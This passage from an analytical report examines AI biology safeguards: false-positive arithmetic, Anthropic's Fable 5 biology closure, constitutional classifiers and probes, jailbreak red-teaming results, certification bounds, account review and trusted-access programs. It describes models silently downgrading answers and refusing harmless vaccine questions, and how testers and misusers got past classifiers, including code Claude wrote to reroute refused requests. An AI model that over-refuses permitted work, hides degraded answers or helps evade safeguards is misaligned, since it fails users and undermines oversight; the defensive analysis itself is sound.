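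Some of the anger was about a different restriction. pharmaphorum reported that researchers were incensed to learn that the model would sometimes downgrade its answers without telling them. According to Fortune (2026), this applied to requests about advanced AI development, while Fable 5 openly redirected questions about biology. Anthropic soon agreed to notify users when it restricted AI development requests too. It also temporarily withdrew the whole model in June, but PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* attributes this to a cybersecurity concern and the export restrictions that followed, not to biology.

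### What Anthropic reopened in August

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a version retrained to follow rewritten rules, which describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company advised on the rules. Anthropic said the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing.

The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand their symptoms or lab results and students learning biology. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic promised professional researchers separate, vetted access.

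Only part of this closed area has much to do with pandemics. A chemical weapon or other misuse of toxicology usually does less harm than a misused virus, and closing toxicology denies answers to people who check whether new drugs are safe, among others. Toxicology may still belong on a list meant to prevent all biological and chemical weapons. But a provider that closes biology because of pandemic risk has a much stronger case for closing parts of virology than for closing toxicology. Molecular design is harder to place because it is a method researchers can use for almost any biological purpose.

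Anthropic loosened the limits again in November with Fable 5.2. In early testing, the company recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If both reductions applied to the same mix of questions, about 9% of the original blocks would remain (0.15 × 0.6), but Anthropic probably measured them on different mixes. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, which Opus 5 handles instead.

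### A million requests, ten of them malicious

A hypothetical example shows why a safeguard against a rare danger blocks so many innocent people. Suppose an AI tool receives one million biology requests, ten of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones, or 9.5 on average. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests blocked | Malicious share of all blocks |
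|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.15% | about 1,500 | 9.5 | 0.63%, or about 1 in 160 |

Harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so a classifier with a 1% error rate blocks far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Even at 0.15%, more than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. The provider therefore cannot treat a single block as evidence of bad intent, and would be wrong to ban or report someone because of it. It could have staff review blocked requests, and the lower error rate would reduce the number they have to read from 10,000 to 1,500 for every million requests received.

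The blocks can be worthwhile even though few requests are malicious. In the earlier virology example, the tool's help added $1 billion of harm per attempt on average. Suppose each of the ten malicious requests belongs to a separate attempt, and half of the people blocked find the same help elsewhere. The blocks then prevent about $4.75 billion of harm, or $475,000 for each harmless request blocked at the 1% rate. If the uplift is a tenth as large, the figure is $47,500. Most blocks on harmless questions cost the asker far less than either amount, particularly when a weaker model answers instead. A few could cost more, for example by delaying a vaccine during an epidemic.

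Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.15% is an 85% reduction, the same as Anthropic reported. In the example, the new classifier still catches 95% of malicious requests, so the change has no downside, and total blocks fall from about 10,009 to 1,509. If the new classifier caught no malicious requests, total blocks would fall to 1,500, which is also an 85% reduction. Anthropic's figure therefore doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through.

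Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, the company presented it as the reduction in biology fallbacks of all kinds. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published the next month, says the classifiers fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would be nearly equivalent if almost all the fallbacks came from elementary questions, but the difference would matter a good deal to a researcher who asks about proteins.

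Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, and that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. This is somewhat reassuring, but "generally" could mean 99% or 85%. To judge the revision, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful test requests the old and new classifiers each caught, preferably as measured by a tester Anthropic did not choose.

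### What the blocks cost researchers

The most worrying reported problem arose during an outbreak of hantavirus, a family of viruses that people catch mainly from rodents. Digital Trends, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, who were trying to work with information about a pathogen. It is unclear from this account how much time they lost or whether anyone came to harm as a result.

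An ordinary user seems to have met a similar obstacle in May 2026, before Fable 5 existed. *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, by pell, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 paused a chat when the user asked how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine, and offered to continue with an older model. This is one unverified report, but few questions about a dangerous virus are more plainly well-meant.

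The inequality for closing a domain measures the lost benefit, B, over a whole year, which hides how much greater the loss can be during an outbreak. An answer that is of little use in most weeks may be very useful when cases are rising. Questions about the pathogen will also increase then, so a classifier that treats the pathogen's name as a warning sign will make most of its mistakes when they matter most. A provider could relax the rule for public health agencies during an emergency, but it would have to arrange this beforehand.

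After Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa, resurged in Nigeria, the federal government called for vaccine candidates. A vaccine researcher there wanted to use the genetic diversity of the strains circulating in the country to choose sequences for a vaccine, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance. By the researcher's account, ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped design vaccine components, which the researcher is now ready to test.

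This was an informal comparison by one person, and nobody has yet shown that the components work. DeepSeek's help reduced the researcher's loss, but an attacker could get the same help, so the researcher asked whether the safeguards had reduced the risk or merely sent people to another system. The answer depends on how good the other system is at the dangerous tasks, which can't be learned from a request about vaccine design.

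The Lassa case also raises a question of fairness, because American companies set these limits while the disease mainly threatens West Africans. Scientists who live where a disease spreads have the most reason to ask about it. Vetted access could make up for this, but only a set of American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Anthropic's model, when the company introduced it in September.

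Professional researchers lose more as the models improve. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. When two outside organizations tested the designs, nearly 50% worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. The public version has the same underlying model, but Anthropic routes this sort of work to Opus. In other areas of science, the safeguards now reduce performance very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and it attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

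According to Digital Trends, OpenAI executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. The company depends more on training the models, extra checks for sensitive questions and action against users' accounts. Its safe completions suit this approach because they give researchers some usable information.

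The companies' approaches overlap, since ChatGPT also held back in the Lassa case and Anthropic's Opus models answer many of the questions that Fable 5 won't. But the two approaches tend to fail in different ways. When a provider blocks most of a subject, its mistakes are mainly refusals of harmless questions, which users report within hours. When it withholds only dangerous details, more of its mistakes are harmful answers, and the people who wanted those answers won't complain. Complaints therefore push providers to answer more biology questions, whether or not that is safe.

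### Harmless questions that add up

Most dangerous projects would consist largely of ordinary work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has observed that users rarely ask a model outright to build a biological weapon. He sees the threat in incremental, highly specialized assistance, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).

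Anthropic described five worrying cases in September 2026. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu research over several weeks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. The researcher used Claude to plan studies, analyze data, interpret experiments and write. Scientists in every field ask for such help. The research was dual-use, because understanding what makes a strain dangerous can help scientists recognize a natural threat early, but could also help someone create a dangerous strain.

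Judging each question separately works badly in such cases. Suppose a harmful project requires 200 answers, 199 of which any graduate student might want. The classifier has only one real chance to detect the project, and even if it does, the tool has still helped with the rest. Counting how often each user is blocked does not solve the problem either. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest biologist who sends 1,000 requests will be blocked about ten times, and someone with a harmful project whose questions look equally ordinary will be blocked about as often.

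One response is to widen the exclusion to cover the harmless pieces. Governments have long made a similar argument, known as the mosaic theory, for withholding documents that are innocuous separately but might reveal secrets in combination. But the theory has no natural stopping point. In the bird flu case the pieces included data analysis and writing, and a provider that refused to help with those would have excluded most of science.

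A provider can instead judge the whole conversation, or everything one account has asked. That would reveal patterns that no single message contains, but the provider has to keep users' messages long enough to compare them. Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 at launch to accept 30 days of retention, and some outside testers withheld their questions from the model as a result. Even a longer record does not always reveal the user's purpose. A legitimate influenza researcher would ask about much the same things as someone who meant harm, and a provider sees only the questions people ask its own tool.

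A project's need for many answers can also help the provider. If all 200 answers are necessary, withholding one may be enough to stop the project, provided the person cannot find it elsewhere. Closing off a narrow area can therefore do a lot of good if it covers knowledge that a dangerous project needs and few other people ask for. Choosing what to restrict this way is better than counting the alarming words in a question, although identifying such knowledge takes expert judgment.

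Falling back to weaker models offers some protection even when nobody can tell what a project is for. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic estimated that these provided only limited uplift and did no expert-level biology, but it was judging its own product, and the estimate applies to the weaker models of the time.

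## How a hosted tool keeps a subject closed

Four safeguards can keep a hosted chatbot from giving a useful answer to someone who asks how to make a virus spread more easily between people. Training inclines the model to refuse, one classifier checks the request, another checks the answer as the model writes it, and the provider can review what the account has asked over days or weeks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compare layers like these to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let something through only where the holes line up.

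### Refusals from the model itself

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to refuse some requests. The model writes several responses to the same request, people or another AI system pick the best one, and further training makes similar responses more likely. For a question about how to spread a virus, the best response is a refusal or a very general answer.

A model trained to refuse questions on a subject outputs only a response, so the provider has no separate verdict to record or adjust. To change what the model refuses, the developer has to train it again. The model still has the knowledge, so it may answer a request unlike those it was trained to refuse.

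Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well refusal training withstands jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. They generated thousands of attempts to get information about chemical weapons and kept only those that worked on a model with no refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected only by refusal training, blocked 14% of them. It would presumably have refused far more of the same questions if someone had asked them plainly, but a determined attacker will keep trying after a plain question fails.

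### Reading the request and the answer

The request classifier runs outside the model. It uses the request and the conversation so far to score how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the provider refuses the request or, as with Claude Fable 5, passes it to a weaker model. The provider can move the threshold without retraining anything. The classifier fails when the wording of a request is a poor guide to what the answer will contain.

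An output classifier can check what the model writes. Chatbots display answers a few words at a time, and few users would wait for a check on the finished text, so the classifier has to run before the answer is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so if the classifier flags a harmful answer late, the user still gets the beginning of it. The surrounding software can also fail. During Anthropic's early tests, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

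It is hard to train a classifier to judge unfinished text. Suppose two training examples open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Half of the examples with that opening turn dangerous, so ordinary training pushes the classifier's estimate of harm for the opening toward 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that gives more weight in training to the tokens where the classifier is most confident of harm. The classifier can then rate the shared opening as harmless and raise its estimate when the dangerous part begins.

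An answer can also look harmless when a classifier checks it without the question. Anthropic's 2026 system therefore replaces the two separate classifiers with one that checks the request first, then the request and answer together.

### From written rules to a working classifier

Real requests from people trying to build weapons are rare, so developers have to invent most of the examples they train a classifier on. Anthropic starts from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules name the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. In the rules on chemical weapons, for instance, acquiring restricted chemicals is on the blocked side, while listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry are on the allowed side. Sharma and colleagues then build the classifier in four steps:

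1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers add a large pool of harmless requests and answers, which they collect from contractors instead of taking them from customers.
3. The developers train a language model, usually smaller than the one it will guard, to tell the two kinds apart. They set its threshold to catch as many harmful examples as possible while keeping false positives below a fixed limit.
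4. Outside testers attack the result, and the developers revise the rules, generate new examples and train again.

Rules about what to allow matter as much as rules about what to block. Sharma and colleagues found that the rules about what to allow were essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that anyone can download, built with a similar method that puts even more emphasis on what to allow. Its rules list legitimate contexts such as journalism, legal and historical discussion, and support for victims. Its developers then generate harmless examples that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent. Such examples are a sensible response to the oversensitivity to single words that Wintermute and colleagues suspected.

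A classifier trained this way is likely to miss any danger the rules omit, because its training data will contain no examples of it. Developers can repair an omission fairly quickly by adding a rule and generating examples for it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often adjust its classifiers to fix a newly found weakness within one to ten days, but that a fundamental flaw could take weeks or months to fix.

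### Block rates, refusals and cost

The first prototype was hard to defeat but too strict to use. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a domain. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 methods they reported got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

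Sharma and colleagues used a sample of the testers' prompts to compare the layers. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. The share was probably this low because many testers had changed the meaning of a question while trying to disguise it. Refusal training reduced it to 14%. Adding a classifier on the request made the biggest difference, reducing it to 2%, and adding another on the answer reduced it to 0.5%.

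The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of the automated attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. With rules that covered all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so covering more kinds of weapon meant several times as many needless refusals.

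Testers never spent 3,000 hours on that practical version. The closest evidence comes from a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model with similar classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate. The company warns that the classifiers it actually deployed were smaller and tuned to produce fewer false positives, so they may have been easier to get past.

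Most of the progress since then has been in reducing computation. The 2026 system first checks every exchange with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds the results to get a score. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, this takes about 20,000 times less computation than running even a small separate classifier, because the model has already done nearly all the work. The probe alone was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests, so the system does not refuse anything based only on the probe's score. It sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a full classifier and combines the two scores.

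Other companies also run a check that takes little compute before one that takes more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, where a fast step discarded most of the picture. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's version starts with a fast classifier that decides only whether the content is about biology, and a slower one then examines the biology content. OpenAI thus uses the subject to choose what to examine more closely, but decides whether to block each request individually.

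Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if one method got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test requests | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
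| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older classifier design added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as it did in 2025, the newest would add less than 1%. A provider can no longer plausibly argue that classifiers are too expensive to run on every conversation.

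The evidence that the newest design is harder to defeat is much weaker, because it comes from very few discoveries. Testers found five serious weaknesses in the two-classifier design in 569,000 requests, and one in the newest design in 198,000. If the two were equally easy to defeat, testers would still have found no more than one in the newest design almost half the time. The improvement in refusals also depends on which design the newest one is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the newest one. All these rates are for rules aimed at weapons, and a closure as broad as Fable 5's blocks far more harmless biology.

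### From block rates to s

In the inequality for closing a domain, s is the share of added misuse that the closure stops. A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful attempts does not make s equal to 0.95, because people can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker gets an answer after 20 attempts on average. Someone who needs 50 answers would be blocked about 950 times. A provider that reviews accounts could hardly overlook that many blocks, compared with about ten for the honest biologist in the earlier example.

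Sharma and colleagues offer a more optimistic calculation. Suppose an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60% of a project's steps and a partial answer at the rest. If the project has 20 steps and each requires a detailed answer, the chance of getting all 20 is about 1 in 27,000 (0.6²⁰). But this assumes that the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because success on one question makes success on the next more likely. The public challenge suggests that earlier success helps but does not guarantee later success. Even people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and they had feedback on their answers that a real attacker would not get.

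Anthropic's safeguards report assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it acknowledges that protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. The assumption is reasonable for novices, but it offers less reassurance about trained biologists, who may need only a few answers outside their own specialty.

Outside testers have kept getting past the safeguards of major chatbots in 2026, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. For any hosted tool, s is therefore below 1 even if nobody turns to another source, and it falls much further when people do. If the safeguards stop 95% of attackers and half of those stopped find the same help elsewhere, s is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48. Stopping 99% would raise s only to 0.50, whereas cutting the share who find a substitute from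 half to a quarter would raise it to 0.71. Once a provider has good classifiers, s depends mainly on what other tools will answer.

### A mathematical limit for narrow tools

Nobody can prove that a classifier will catch the next jailbreak. The domain certification method of Emde and colleagues does give a proof, though of something narrower. It uses the small guide model described earlier, which has read only text from the permitted domain. The system accepts an answer only if

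log₂ [L(y | x) ÷ G(y)] ≤ k × N.

L(y | x) is the probability that the large model gives answer y to request x. G(y) is the probability that the guide gives the same answer without seeing the request. N is the length of the answer in tokens, and k is a setting the operator chooses. The limit has to grow with N because the gap between the two models widens with every token, even for a good answer.

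If the system makes at most T attempts before giving up, the probability that it ever gives answer y is no higher than

T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y).

The system accepts y only when L(y | x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), so the chance that it produces and accepts y on any one attempt is at most that amount. Over T attempts, the chance is at most T times that amount. The limit does not depend on x, so it holds however the user words the request.

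The table applies the rule to two ten-token answers, with one attempt and k set to 2. The per-token probabilities come from an example by Emde and colleagues.

| | Permitted answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio of the two over ten tokens | about 1,000 | 10 billion |
| Highest ratio the system accepts | about 1 million | about 1 million |
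| Accepted? | Yes | No |
| Upper limit on the chance of this answer | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 100 trillion |

The limit for the permitted answer does not restrict the tool, even though it looks low, because the large model would produce that exact wording only once in 10 billion times anyway. The limit for the off-topic answer would hold even if a user found a request that made the large model almost certain to give that answer.

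A tighter limit makes the system reject more good answers. Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, counting a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly and the system accepted the answer. The model scored 73.4% with no limit, 66.7% with a limit of 1 in 100,000 on each answer in a set of off-topic answers, and 47.7% with a limit of 1 in 10 billion. An operator who wanted the roughly one-in-a-billion limit from the earlier example would have to accept a score between 47.7% and 66.7%.

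The method suits a narrow tool because the guide can be small and crude. For the medical test, Emde and colleagues trained one on about 200,000 pairs of questions and answers, and it only had to recognize medical language. A general assistant that excludes only part of virology would need a guide trained on almost everything else, including vaccines, cell culture and the history of epidemics. That guide would probably assign a fairly high probability to a dangerous virology answer, because the answer would use much the same language as the permitted text. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a simple guide may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

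The guide also evaluates answers without their questions. In one of the paper's examples, a tax chatbot could properly say "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but the system might accept the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. The limit also applies to each exact wording separately, and a harmful answer could be worded in so many ways that the researchers have no practical way to add up the probabilities.

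### Reviewing the account

Account review uses a longer record than the other safeguards. The tool's provider looks at the account's stored messages, earlier blocks and sign-up details to decide whether to ignore the activity, investigate it, or ban the user and perhaps inform the authorities. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on stored conversations than on live ones, since nobody is waiting for a reply, and investigators follow up on some of what the classifiers flag. In cybersecurity, Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 that it had identified through automated safeguards and investigations.

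By the time a provider reviews an account, the user already has the answers. Review also depends on stored messages, so it cannot work for customers whose messages the provider has promised not to keep. It also relies on each account belonging to one person.

### Five biology cases from September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases, found through account review, that the company thought could support weapons development. One was the bird flu research in which blocks had kept the user on weaker models.

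In another case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it spread more easily or escape immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Investigators followed up and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

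The platform's operator also sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code, because the operator had described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The rerouting is direct evidence that blocked users switch to other tools, which lowers s. The case does not show how much the other model helped them.

In a third case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one account through a reseller. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The classifiers allowed it because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days, and reviewing them as one user's history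 would have been misleading.

The remaining two cases involved venoms and toxins, so they have little to do with pandemics. Anthropic had built the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons. These researchers were specialists designing new molecules, largely for stated medical purposes, so the classifiers let most of their work through, as intended. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

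All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Some press coverage claims more than the company does. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes the cases as examples of Anthropic's models "being used to develop biological weapons". The users did hide where they were or what their work was for. But a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location even to edit a harmless paper with Claude, so hiding it is weak evidence of intent. The instruction to keep descriptions vague is more suspicious, though researchers also keep secrets from rivals.

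Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it regards as adversaries. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse, though the company doesn't say exactly how many. Nobody can tell from the search how many efforts it missed.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, along with the techniques and some of the biological agents. It had good reason to, since naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them. Anthropic also has an interest in the lesson it draws, which supports its policies of storing messages and vetting users. But several details are awkward for the company, such as how quickly a banned operator returned, and Anthropic would probably have left them out if it had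 written the report only to promote its safeguards.

The toxin cases also support Anthropic's main argument that in highly technical work a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" because it cannot reliably identify a user's intent. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for users it has vetted.

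## Who may still ask

If a vaccine designer and an attacker ask a chatbot the same question, a classifier that receives only the text has to treat them alike. Wybitul calls this the dual-use dilemma and argues that reading the text more carefully can't resolve it.

Wybitul borrows a solution from computer security, where administrators use access controls to set which users can open which files. A provider would refuse doubtful questions by default, and people could unlock certain kinds of answers by proving something about themselves outside the conversation.

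### Sorting the questions and checking the people

Experts would first sort a field's knowledge into categories by risk. Governments already grade pathogens and chemicals, but mostly as whole organisms or compounds. Wybitul wants experts to divide work on a pathogen into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often people use each piece for good and bad ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it lists the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, everyone could get basic knowledge, but users would need to prove their identity to get gene-editing protocols and hold a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins.

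The provider would then check the user's identity once, which costs less than $2. The check gives investigators a name if something goes wrong, which may deter some people, but it does not show that the user is harmless. For the riskiest categories, the provider would rely on certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

When a user, verified or not, asks a question, the system would classify the answer as the model writes it and compare the category with the user's permissions. If the category is clearly closed to that user, the system would refuse and tell the user which check would open it. If it is unclear whether the category is closed, the system could let the model finish, keep fuller records and hold the answer for review.

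Wybitul considers three ways to do the sorting. A provider could train a separate model for each set of permissions, so that the public version lacked the dangerous knowledge, but it might have to maintain dozens of models. It could use classifiers, which already work reasonably well. Or it could train one model in which knowledge of a subject such as virology sits in a module that switches on only when needed. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge. The last option is the most attractive, but it was entirely theoretical when Wybitul proposed it.

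### What the check leaves unsolved

Wybitul's title says that access controls "will solve" the dilemma. For harmless questions that tools now refuse, this is close to true. The provider can limit verification to questions it would otherwise refuse, so an honest user can either accept the refusal, as before, or get verified. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. But a provider that used to refuse everyone takes on at least some risk by answering some people, and the paper doesn't test how many attackers the checks would deter.

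The provider would have to require verification for harmful questions that tools now answer for anyone, which would burden honest users. Wybitul estimates that this would affect 0.85% of queries, based on searching the topic labels of a million Claude conversations for fragments such as "virus", "cell" and "neuro". Many conversations about nerves have nothing to do with pathogens, so the figure is probably too high for the accounts it covers. However, those were all free or individual paid accounts, and laboratories with business contracts presumably ask about pathogens more often. The same method gave 2.98% for biology of any kind.

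The larger difficulty for the provider is knowing both who is asking and why. A passport shows someone's identity and a certificate shows their qualifications, but neither shows their purpose. With access controls, the provider has to guess about each applicant instead of each question. This is still an improvement, because the provider makes far fewer guesses and can take weeks over each one. Wybitul claims less in the text than in the title, describing the framework as a high-level proposal and a first step.

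### The programs at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both now run trusted-access programs, which give fuller answers to users or institutions they have vetted. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes how organizations can use the company's general models for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* covers a separate family of specialized life sciences models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program.

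| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations that do biology research | Organizations worldwide with a business contract; laboratories at US universities | Life-science professionals and organizations |
| What the company checks | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and whether the research fits the institution's mission | The organization, its research and its intended use | Applicants' standing, in a program developed with the US government |
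| What opens | Biology research on general models | Specialized models in two tiers, Discovery and Research | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| What stays closed | Uses outside the approved application | Use by outsiders, including through a customer's own products | Whatever the other safeguards block, such as cyberattacks |
| Monitoring | Customer oversees access and reports suspected misuse within 24 hours | OpenAI monitors use, more strictly in the Discovery tier | Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default |

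Applicants to OpenAI's biology program declare which safeguards they have against wrongdoing by their own staff. These include channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. OpenAI can ask for documents, but it relies at least partly on the applicant's word, and a false statement is a breach of contract. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund.

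GPT-Rosalind began as a program for American business customers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved people in a secure setting. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, as Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reports. In September 2026, OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide.

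OpenAI and a gene-therapy company tested the model on predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do, and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts by the model ranked above the 95th percentile. Choosing the best of ten overstates how well the model usually does, but the comparison suggests that scientists without access may be missing a lot.

To get access to GPT-Rosalind, a verified member of an organization applies, OpenAI reviews the application, and an owner or administrator separately accepts the terms. The organization then decides which of its members can use the model. Approval for one laboratory does not cover the rest of its university.

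The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for work at the frontier of biology, and a limited set of its customers can use the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Research users less strictly than Discovery users, although Research users have the more capable models. This makes sense if the additional review before admission is good enough to replace some of the monitoring. But admission happens once, and people's circumstances and intentions can change afterward.

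In May 2026, OpenAI also began to sponsor access for people who build defenses. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites qualified developers anywhere to apply for sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind and help launching their tools. The first participants include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders. OpenAI also extended access to selected American and allied government partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which is working toward the 100-day target for new vaccines.

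OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) adds an access route for governments, in which experts review the scientific work the model supports. OpenAI can narrow or revoke access if circumstances change.

Anthropic instead gives approved users the same underlying model as the public, but relaxes the biology safeguards and leaves the others on. Its June 2026 plan, as The Decoder described it, was to give selected researchers Fable 5 without any biology and chemistry safeguards. The September version is more cautious because it has safeguards designed for professional research and development.

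The relaxed safeguards may matter more to biologists than the choice of model. In a protein design test reported by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the weaker Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. This is only one test, but for that task a scientist would lose little by using Opus if Anthropic removed the safeguards.

Anthropic is also shifting the storage of conversations to customers through a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated software checks the conversations where they are stored, and Anthropic says any human review is by default the customer's job. A careful company could catch a dishonest employee this way, but if the organization itself is dishonest, its own staff would by default do any human review.

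### A laboratory run with the British government

In autumn 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times calls the first of its kind in the world. The lab is supposed to use AI to discover medicines and vaccines faster, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to work with the lab on research and to provide trusted access to its Gemini and specialized science models.

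A government can vet people better than a company can. It can check police and intelligence records, which sometimes contain evidence of a person's intentions, and it earns nothing from admitting another customer. It can also coordinate access with the public laboratories and health agencies that would use the answers in an outbreak.

The funding is less reassuring, because up to two-thirds of it could come from two companies whose models the lab is meant to help keep safe. The lab would need their cooperation anyway, since only they can provide the models. But a regulator or Parliament should be able to see what happens when the companies dislike the lab's findings.

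### Insiders and stolen accounts

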